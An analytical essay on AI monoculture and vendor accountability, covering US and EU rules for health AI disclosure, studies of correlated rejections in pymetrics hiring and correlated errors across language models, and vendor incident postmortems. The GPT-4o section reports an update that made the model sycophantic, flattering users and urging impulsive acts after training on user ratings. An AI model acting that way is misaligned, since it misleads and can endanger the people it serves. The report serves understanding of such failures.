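When ONC adopted HTI-1, it predicted that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate models. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone. In the HTI-5 proposal, ONC said it had found no evidence or published research showing such benefits and understood that they were "not being realized."

ONC reached this conclusion before the cards had been in use for a full year. Michigan's first study of version 1 appeared 20 months after its data ended, so even a team that started in January 2025 would have struggled to publish anything by December. But there are other reasons to doubt the $3 billion. A paper in a leading medical journal exposed version 1's weaknesses in 2021, and many hospitals were still using the model four years later. A few entries on a card would probably have had less influence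 than that paper.

HTI-5 is estimated to save $1.55 billion, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). This figure is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, at a discount rate of 7%. It covers all the changes in HTI-5, so withdrawing the card requirement accounts for only part of it.

Some of the burden that vendors complained about had little to do with disclosure. HTI-1 required their software to support predictive tools that used any item in a national data standard, including unlikely predictors such as the type of a patient's phone number. The HTI-5 proposal dealt with this separately by shortening the list of data, a change ONC could have made while keeping the model cards.

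ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, argues that cheaper certification will bring in more competitors and give hospitals more choice. This is a serious argument when the concern is that too many hospitals depend on one vendor. Writing a model card costs a small company about as much as a large one, but the small company has fewer customers to spread the cost over. Cards could also help a new competitor, however, because it has no established reputation and needs a way to show that its model is better than Epic's.

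Record vendors also objected that the rule was unfair to them. In an April 2025 letter quoted in the proposal, their trade association said it was "simply unacceptable" to regulate certified software but not other companies' health AI. ONC acknowledged that it had no authority over those companies. Bonta replied that ONC should not lower its standards to the "lowest common denominator." The gap in coverage was limited, because most hospitals with predictive models use their record vendor's. When the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) welcomed several of ONC's decisions but did not mention the cards.

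When ONC adopted HTI-1, it cited two Biden administration executive orders, both of which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Another Trump order required agencies to review actions taken under one of them, Biden's AI order. ONC noted that it had proposed the cards more than six months before Biden's AI order was issued, but said that the proposal and the order had similar aims. Bonta argued, citing court decisions, that an executive order cannot by itself justify changing a regulation.

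In his letter, Bonta also proposed that ONC consider revising the cards if hospitals found them hard to use, a remedy that fits the evidence better than repeal. For the sepsis model, it would have made a large difference to add how the developer defined the outcome and which predictions the accuracy figures included. In June 2026, HHS leaders reported that the health sector still wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools (Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

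### What remains in federal law

ONC's final rule left the safety of algorithms to the FDA and to the federal nondiscrimination rule, according to Nonalgorithmic. Both leave large gaps.

The FDA reviews medical devices, but in 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a device. One condition for exempting software for health professionals is that they can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. FDA guidance recommends that vendors explain a tool's logic and the data behind it, but the guidance is not binding, and the agency does not check exempt products before they go on sale.

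It remains unclear whether sepsis alerts fall within the exemption, even after the FDA's 2026 guidance and its clearance of Bayesian Health's product. The FDA generally does not regulate administrative software, which includes some of Epic's other models, such as those that predict missed appointments. These models can still harm patients. Bonta's letter describes a missed-appointment model at the University of California, San Francisco, that led clinics to double-book poor and marginalized patients more often than others.

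The nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals and other health care providers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Hospitals could get much of the information they needed for the first step from model cards. From December 28, federal certification no longer requires vendors to tell hospitals which tools use these inputs, though hospitals still have a duty to find out.

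The rule also covers only discrimination. A hospital can use a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases in every group of patients without breaking the rule. A hospital that looked only for race among the inputs of a score like Impact Pro would have missed the racial bias, which came from the choice to predict costs.

### Writing disclosure into the contract

Hospitals can still get the information by requiring it in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic advises them to require the 31 attributes at purchase and again with every model update. Many vendors may readily agree for existing models, because they have already written those cards, but they have less reason to write cards for new ones. WEDI, a health data industry group, warned ONC that vendors might keep their products unchanged at first but, as the products evolved, drop functions that certification no longer required (TechTarget).

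The 31 attributes would be a reasonable start, but the earlier cases suggest some more valuable contract terms. A hospital would want the definition of the outcome, a list of all inputs, the time of the last prediction counted in each accuracy figure, and the results of every outside test the vendor knows about, including unfavorable ones. Epic's practice is to send significant safety findings to every user. A contract could make this an obligation with a deadline, and extend it to updates and other customers' decisions to pause a model. The hospital should also keep the right to publish its own results, since a fault at one site may well be present at hundreds.

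Medicare has used its power as a customer to press AI vendors to comply with its requirements. In a pilot program called WISeR, six vendors help decide whether Medicare will approve treatments in advance. Within three months, the agency that runs Medicare had sent compliance demands to four of them over problems including late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and review by human clinicians raised the approval rate to 84%. This difference is known only because both decisions were recorded. The agency did not announce its demands, and the public learned of them only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

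Few hospitals have Medicare's bargaining power. A rural hospital with 25 beds can't easily dictate terms to the company that supplies its entire record system, and it may have nobody who knows which terms to ask for. A large academic center might negotiate much better terms, but its contract would not help the rural hospital, which might never learn what the vendor had disclosed. Under HTI-1, Epic had to prepare one card for each model and give the same information to every customer, which is more efficient than several hundred separate negotiations.

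### What the European Union requires of vendors

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on vendors whether or not their customers ask for information. The duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

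Under the Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that want to build it into their products, and must keep that documentation current. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits, and include its intended tasks, technical requirements and some information about the training data. The Act's list of minimum contents does not mention test results, so HTI-1 required more in that respect. If a software company builds a note-writing assistant on a language model, the company is entitled to the documentation, but the hospital that buys the assistant is not.

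Suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The Act does not expressly require the supplier to warn its other customers at the same time. Those customers would have to learn of the fault from the authorities, from the supplier's updated documentation or through their contracts.

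The rules for high-risk systems come closer to what version 1's users needed. This category includes many AI systems that are medical devices or parts of them. Vendors must tell users how accurate a system is and what its known limits are. They must also collect and analyze performance data for as long as the system is in use. If a vendor has reason to think that a system no longer complies with the Act, it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, users. The vendor of a sepsis model would have to look for problems across its customers instead of waiting for one of them to publish a study. A disappointing AUROC might not count as noncompliance, though, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without setting a figure.

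None of these duties for high-risk AI systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. For now, European hospitals rely mostly on medical device law, which requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act will leave most incident reporting for medical devices to that law.

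### Supervisors who can inspect the supplier

All these duties depend heavily on what a vendor chooses to look for and report. Financial supervisors in the EU can also investigate suppliers directly. Banks and insurers rely on a few technology companies, much as hospitals rely on Epic, and a failure at one of them could disrupt many institutions at once. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets supervisors designate such companies as critical. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

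Every bank must keep a register of its technology contracts and make it available to its supervisor. The European authorities use these registers to identify critical suppliers, meaning those whose failure would affect many institutions or whose customers could not easily switch. They can then demand documents from a critical supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that obstructs them faces daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The recommendations are not directly binding, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the supplier's service.

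No American health agency has comparable powers over record vendors. An agency with such powers could have asked Epic in June 2021 how many hospitals were running version 1 and what Epic had told them about Michigan's results. It could also have recommended a date for retiring the model.

But DORA would not have been enough to find the fault. It covers outages, cyberattacks and other threats to the operation of financial services, and version 1 was operating normally, so a health supervisor could have inspected Epic's servers and found nothing wrong. To discover that the model was following doctors' suspicions, the supervisor would have needed patient outcomes from hospitals and statisticians who knew to exclude predictions made after treatment began.

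## One hiring vendor, and whether a second vendor would help

Employers buy screening software from a few vendors, much as hospitals get prediction models from Epic. A job seeker can easily apply to four employers in a year that use the same vendor, whereas few patients visit four hospitals in a year that use the same model. If that vendor's algorithms keep rejecting the same person, applying to more employers helps less than the person would expect.

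*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with records from the vendor pymetrics. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. It recommends applicants who score above 0.5. On average, 41.8% were not recommended. The researchers count them as rejected, because a position attracted about 2,400 applications on average and hiring managers were unlikely to look at people the software hadn't recommended.

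### Racial disparities that the average hid

US regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for discrimination in hiring. A selection process raises concern if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which satisfies the rule. Researchers at pymetrics had published a similar result.

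But the rule is meant to be applied to one job at a time. When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 82 of 772 positions (10.6%) failed the rule for Black applicants and 47 of 883 (5.3%) failed it for Asian applicants, compared with 4 of 877 (0.5%) for white applicants. These counts allow for the false positives expected from testing hundreds of positions.

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the software recommends 60 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones. For a finance job with the same numbers of applicants, it recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white ones. Across both jobs, it recommends 45% of Black applicants and 50% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.9, but the ratio for the finance job alone is 0.6.

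The positions that failed the rule received 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants'. Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026) and Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) describe these figures as shares of applicants, but the shares of applicants who applied to at least one such position were higher, at 31% and 19%. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the leading group, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward. The true number is probably larger, since only 40% of applicants reported their race.

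Stanford HAI, an institute for human-centered AI, also writes that the tools "increase racial bias". The study can't show an increase, because nobody knows how the same employers would have screened the same people without the software. The cause of the disparities is also unknown. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that behavior in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having people pop balloons, and someone who has been poor may play it more cautiously. The models also learn from each client's current employees, who may not be diverse.

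Each employer could have checked its own positions for these disparities if it collected applicants' race. Bana had the impression that firms often don't know what their filters do, and said that buyers tend to trust a product when they read that someone has audited it. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the official example calculation appears to merge data from several employers. Merging data in this way hid the disparities in pymetrics's own figures.

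### Rejected by every employer

Of the people who applied to four positions through pymetrics, 10% were recommended for none of them, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Whether these rates are high depends on how many people would have been rejected for every position if the decisions had been independent.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani and others, introduced a measure for this. It divides the observed share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if decisions were independent. Independent decisions, where r is 0 in the variance formula, give a ratio of 1. If three firms each reject 30% of applicants independently, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of applicants fail at all three. If 10% actually fail at all three, the ratio is 3.7. If the firms use the same model and cutoff, the same 30% fail at all three and the ratio is about 11.

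The baseline in the pymetrics study works the same way but uses the actual rejection rate of each position. For someone who applied to positions X, Y and Z, it multiplies the three rates, then averages the results over all applicants. The observed rates of rejection from every position were significantly above this baseline at every number of applications. As a rough comparison, if four decisions were independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, 3.1% of applicants would be rejected all four times. The observed figure was 10%, a little over three times as high.

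For ten applications, the same calculation gives a ratio of about 250, but this doesn't mean the correlation is stronger. The expected share shrinks quickly as the number of applications grows, so even a modest correlation produces a very large ratio. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them is about 21 people.

### Whether the shared vendor caused it

Some of the correlation comes from the vendor. The researchers found 42 models that pymetrics used for more than one employer, and each model gives an applicant the same score whichever employer uses it. But few people applied to two employers that used the same model. More often, different models scored the same stored game results. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so one poor performance can hurt every application they make in that period.

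But the baseline ignores differences between applicants. Suppose half of them have a 20% chance of rejection at any firm and the other half have a 60% chance, perhaps because they are less qualified. The average rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline predicts that 2.6% will be rejected by all four firms. If every firm decides independently, with no shared algorithm, the true figure is 6.6% (the average of 0.2⁴ and 0.6⁴), about 2.6 times the baseline. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and they acknowledge that this limits the finding.

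People also tend to stop applying once they have a job, so those who submitted a fourth application are disproportionately people whose earlier ones had failed. This would raise the observed rate above the baseline.

Bommasani and colleagues tested their baseline on data from an experiment in which Kline and others sent about 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies. The baseline fitted those data well. For example, it predicted that 33.3% of fictional applicants with four applications would get no response from any company, and the actual figure was 28.9%. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be specific to centralized algorithmic screening.

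This comparison is weaker than it looks because both of the other explanations for the excess were missing from the experiment. Kline and others designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so the applicants hardly differed in quality. The applicants were also fictional, so none of them stopped applying after getting an offer. The employers might have looked just as independent if they had all shared a vendor.

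A simulation in the same study deals with one of these problems. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 randomly chosen applicants with 495 of its models, whether or not the person had applied for those jobs. Even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. The researchers then drew random sets of positions for each person from those that similar applicants had applied for. It took 25 applications to bring the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. Since nobody in the simulation stops applying after an offer, the remaining correlation must come from the applicants' qualities, the games or the models. To separate these causes, someone would have to screen the same applicants with another vendor's software, and no such test appears to exist.

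The results came out in May 2026, more than seven years after the records begin in December 2018. The records end in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics, so they are weak evidence of how its successor's models perform today. An applicant would have had almost no chance of noticing the pattern, and each employer saw only its own decisions, but the vendor had everyone's results and could have looked for the pattern at any time.

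### How a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that even without a shock or malfunction, firms may all choose a more accurate shared algorithm and end up with worse hires than if they had all kept their less accurate human reviewers.

In one model of hiring, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy an algorithm that gives the same ranking to every firm that buys it.

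Here is an example with invented numbers. Ann is an outstanding candidate, while Bob and Carl are ordinary and equally good. A firm's own reviewers rank Ann first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 66% of the time, second 20% and third 14%, so it is more accurate. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring Ann.

| | Competitor uses its own reviewers | Competitor uses the algorithm |
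|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own reviewers | 44% | 42% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 48% | 43% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both buy it. Each then has a 43% chance of hiring Ann, compared with 44% if both had kept their own reviewers.

This is because Ann gets only one evaluation under the shared ranking. The algorithm ranks her third 14% of the time, and then both firms pass her over. With separate reviewers, the first firm misses her 40% of the time, but the second firm then has a 70% chance of preferring her to the other remaining candidate, so both firms miss her only 12% of the time.

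Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better, on average, than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also do better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will rationally adopt, even though doing so leaves them jointly worse off.

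The losses from sharing an algorithm are small in the paper's examples. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. With two firms and three candidates, in another example, the loss is about 4%. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the reviewers, sharing it is better. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can gain by using the same ranking as its competitor. The theorem also assumes that human reviewers make independent mistakes. Real reviewers read the same résumés and often favor the same universities, so going back to them would probably restore less independence than the theorem assumes.

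This loss arises because firms compete for the same people. Hospitals don't compete for septic patients in this way, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to Epic's sepsis alerts.

### Language models from different companies

Institutions could try to reduce monoculture by buying from different vendors. According to Stanford HAI, developers are now building hiring tools with language models, which come from many companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 of these models to see how much they differ.

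One study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

Having the same developer made little difference. On the first leaderboard, it raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points after accounting for accuracy. On the second, it added about 7 points, and a shared architecture added about 8 more. Accuracy mattered more than developer on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A buyer who picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore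 get two models that make much the same errors.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which language models scored real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms use the same model for the same job description, they interview the same people, and 75% of applicants get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, that share fell to about 20%. It would be about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if each firm picked its interviewees independently at random. Some exclusion is reasonable, because some applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

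A forecasting study appears to give even stronger evidence of shared errors, but the correlation it reports depends heavily on how it measured those errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, from three different developers, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three work as a single oracle with some noise.

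### Shared mistakes or hard questions

In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise an objection to research on correlated errors: if two students both fail the hardest questions in an exam, one did not necessarily copy from the other. The objection carries some weight coming from them, since Garg co-wrote the study by Kim and colleagues and Raghavan helped found the theory of monoculture.

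They reanalyzed the data from both leaderboards with a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability θ for each model j, and a difficulty d and a sensitivity to ability a for each item i, and sets the probability of a correct response at

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A higher d means an easier item. The researchers treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method can also allow for wrong answers that are unusually tempting. They then checked whether pairs of models still agreed more than these probabilities implied. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

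A second experiment showed that this correction can go too far. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the correlation between them almost disappeared, although these models probably share designs and training data. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes, so it counts a blind spot shared by all the models as difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the leaderboard data can't show whether the models have little in common beyond the questions or so much in common that the method can't detect it.

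The objection is most serious for Spiro's correlation of 0.77. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error is therefore negative or zero when an event happens and positive or zero when it doesn't. Suppose two forecasters give an average of 65% to events that happen and 35% to events that don't, with independent scatter of 20 percentage points. If half of the events happen, they are about as accurate as Spiro's three models, and their errors have a correlation of 0.75 even though they share nothing but the outcomes. The 0.77 is therefore very weak evidence of a common bias.

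Kim and colleagues' results hold up better. Someone who uses a second model to check the first cares mainly about how often both give the same wrong answer, and much less about why, so the raw 60% is the right figure for that purpose. It does not prove that the models share a flaw, because some wrong answers tempt everyone. The higher agreement among accurate models may have a similar explanation, since a good model's few errors will tend to be on tricky questions or ones with a mistake in the answer key.

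In the hiring study, applicants correspond to questions, and those most employers would reject correspond to hard questions. The objection therefore weakens the finding about applicants being rejected everywhere they apply, but it doesn't affect the racial disparities, which come from comparing groups within a single position.

### When every model is wrong

Adding more models helps only if at least one of them is right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems. Every model was wrong on the same 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that they all answered. A system that picks one of the models' answers, by voting or any other rule, could therefore have scored at most 94.8% on those 330 problems.

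With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. The answer key could also be wrong on some of the 17, which would make every model look wrong at once. Still, the observed rate is more than double the 2.3% that Chen predicted by applying a standard statistical model to the correlations between pairs of AI models.

Pairwise correlations can miss failures shared by three or more models. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and any two of them are both wrong on a quarter, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three might then be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. A buyer who compared the models two at a time couldn't tell these cases apart.

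Chen also measured the correlation between errors among 15 leading and cheaper models answering a mix of fairly easy questions. It averaged 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different ones. A standard formula, N/[1 + (N − 1)r], converts N models with an average error correlation of r into an equivalent number of independent models. Ten models are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones at a correlation of 0.53, and about 1.9 at 0.46. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on a single model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents, and a market made up of them forecast no better than one agent alone.

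The models do differ on some questions. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the best of the 15 scored 85%, but for 97% of the questions at least one model was right, partly through lucky guesses. It is hard to know which model to believe. On the easier mix, always choosing a correct model when there was one would have added 4.4 percentage points to the best model's score. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, and the most successful gained about half a percentage point, which could have been chance.

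### Choosing a second model by how it behaves

If the developer's name is a poor guide to independence, a buyer could measure how differently two models behave. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose doing this with file compression. A compression program shortens text by finding repeated patterns. If two models' responses compress much better together than separately, they have many patterns in common. Tieman and Markou repeat the calculation with the characters shuffled so they can remove the effects of response length and of the characters each model uses.

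They applied this to responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then checked which pairs made the same mistakes on ten unrelated sets of test questions. Pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets, but the relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of about −0.22 after adjusting for the models' accuracy and for similarity in the meaning of their responses. Jo and colleagues' objection largely doesn't apply to this comparison, because all the pairs answered the same questions and the chance baseline was calculated separately for each question.

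By majority vote, groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. That is a useful gain for a test that requires only the models' outputs, but most of the errors remain.

### Several models from one set of data

A vendor could also supply different models to different clients. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask how much this can reduce the probability that all k of the vendor's models are wrong about the same person when the vendor has only one dataset.

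Whether a second vendor would help depends on where the errors come from. Many training methods involve chance, for example in the model's starting values. If a model misjudges someone because of an unlucky training run, the vendor can train again on the same data and may get a model that judges that person correctly. Cohen and colleagues prove that for replicable training methods, the probability that every model fails falls exponentially with the number of models trained. A replicable method usually produces the same model from different samples of data if its internal random choices stay the same.

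Retraining does not help if the error comes from a gap in the data. Suppose 1% of qualified applicants have an unusual background, and the vendor trains its models on 100 records of qualified people. The chance that none of the 100 has that background is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, every model the vendor trains on those records may reject such applicants. Reducing the 37% chance to 1% takes about 460 records, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 690. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method needs more data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ) to get the probability of a joint failure down to γ.

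Splitting the data into separate parts, one for each model, makes the errors independent. If a model trained on one part is wrong about a person with probability q, then t such models are all wrong about that person with probability qᵗ. But each model learns from less data, so each is likely to make more errors. Splitting the data might help an applicant who applies to many employers, but it would probably hurt someone who applies to only one.

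The proof of the exponential improvement concerns how often the models differ from the labels the vendor treats as correct. The improvement does not protect against labels that are wrong for the purpose, as billing codes were for sepsis and future costs were for medical need.

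## Faulty updates to general-purpose models

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model kept the same weights for years, but a general-purpose model can change overnight because customers usually get whatever version the vendor is running on its servers. In GPT-4o's first year in ChatGPT, OpenAI made five major updates to the model under the same name. Most updates presumably improve a model, but a bad one can reach every customer at about the same time.

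OpenAI and Anthropic have both publicly described how such changes went wrong. Outsiders can't check most of the details, and each company was writing about its own mistakes. Still, both companies admitted a good deal that nobody else could have discovered.

### A more flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24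 hours.

OpenAI did not say what share of users got flattering answers. The rollout was complete, so the update could have affected anyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT that weekend, and ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). The fault apparently never reached the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the model (*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*). The same paper points out that a flattering model is dangerous in medicine because it may agree with a user's mistaken suggestion.

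OpenAI trains a model by having it write responses, scoring them with several reward signals, and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

As an invented example, suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.76 to 0.63. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.64, even though the scores on each signal are the same.

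OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the ones it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more of them. A hospital that tested version 1 of the sepsis model against billing codes would have had the same problem.

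OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to hold back any release that behaved badly, even if its A/B test results were good. It also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle. A clinic whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend would therefore have had no reason to test it again.

### Faults in the servers that run Claude

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's models gave worse answers even though nobody had retrained them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to the systems that run the models and route requests to them.

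| Fault | Began | Models | Share of requests | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | September 4 to 16, later on Amazon Bedrock |
| Stray foreign characters and errors in code | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not given | September 2 |
| The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not given | September 4 to 12 |

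The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for very long inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers sent many more requests to them by mistake. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong servers.

A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users, because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests failed at random, someone who sent 45 of them would have about a 30% chance of at least one failure. In practice the failures were clustered, because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some users saw far more failures than others.

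Misrouting was far less common for customers who used the same model through other companies' clouds. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, so two hospitals using Sonnet 4 through different services could have accurately reported opposite experiences.

The dropped-word fault shows how hard such problems can be to reproduce. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word and then picks among the likely ones. A shortcut for finding the most likely words occasionally dropped the top one. An earlier patch had hidden this bug until August, when Anthropic removed the patch because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as which operations the computer had just run.

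Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its benchmarks had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic declared the incident over on September 17, six weeks after the misrouting began, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). The GPT-4o fault was probably quicker to find because it changed the model's general manner, which any user might notice, while the faults in Claude were intermittent.

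### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

The best-documented incident of 2026 also comes from Anthropic, whose *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes to the software around the model. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not customers who used the models through the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown a slight loss of quality, which it considered acceptable in exchange for shorter waits. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

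On March 26, Anthropic tried to save money and time by deleting old reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Human and automated code review, several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. Two unrelated experiments inside the company had made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. When engineers later gave the faulty code to two Claude models to review, Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not.

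On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited final responses to 100 words unless a task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic had removed the instruction by April 20.

Anthropic did not report what share of users these changes affected. Users again noticed the problems first, and some canceled their subscriptions. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Because the three changes started on different dates and affected different users, the complaints again looked like a vague, general decline.

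Customers may learn very little when a problem begins. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was looking into degraded performance of its model GPT-6.1 Sol in three parts of the API. Eight minutes later, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) gave no cause or estimate of how many requests were affected. That is understandable so early, but a hospital reading the notice could not have told whether answers were late, missing or wrong.

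### Why a clinical note is harder to check than a sepsis score

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with its later record of whether the patient developed sepsis. A note about a 20-minute conversation has no single correct version to compare it with, because many different notes would be acceptable. A bad note can leave out an allergy, invent a symptom, or record something the patient said about a relative as if it were about the patient.

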